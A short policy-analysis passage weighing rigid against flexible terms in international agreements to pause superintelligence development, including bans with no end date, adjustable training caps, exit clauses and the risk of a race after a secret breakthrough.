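The strongest supporters of rigid terms think the danger will last, which implies that a ban should have no end date. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Scher and colleagues, who write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", would postpone superintelligence "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges".

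But even Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the training threshold, and they acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". A government could reasonably want a permanent ban with an adjustable cap.

Finke expects a state's assessment of AI's risks and benefits to change "more quickly than in other policy domains", so he thinks governments will want an agreement that leaves open "a plausible path to exit".

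The two sides disagree about what usually makes a government want to leave. Flexible terms let the agreement adapt if the government has learned that AI is safer than it feared, but they also let it leave lawfully and start a race if it has found a way to win. After a secret breakthrough, the government that gives notice of withdrawal may be the one that knows less, and it may be wrong about what its rival has found.
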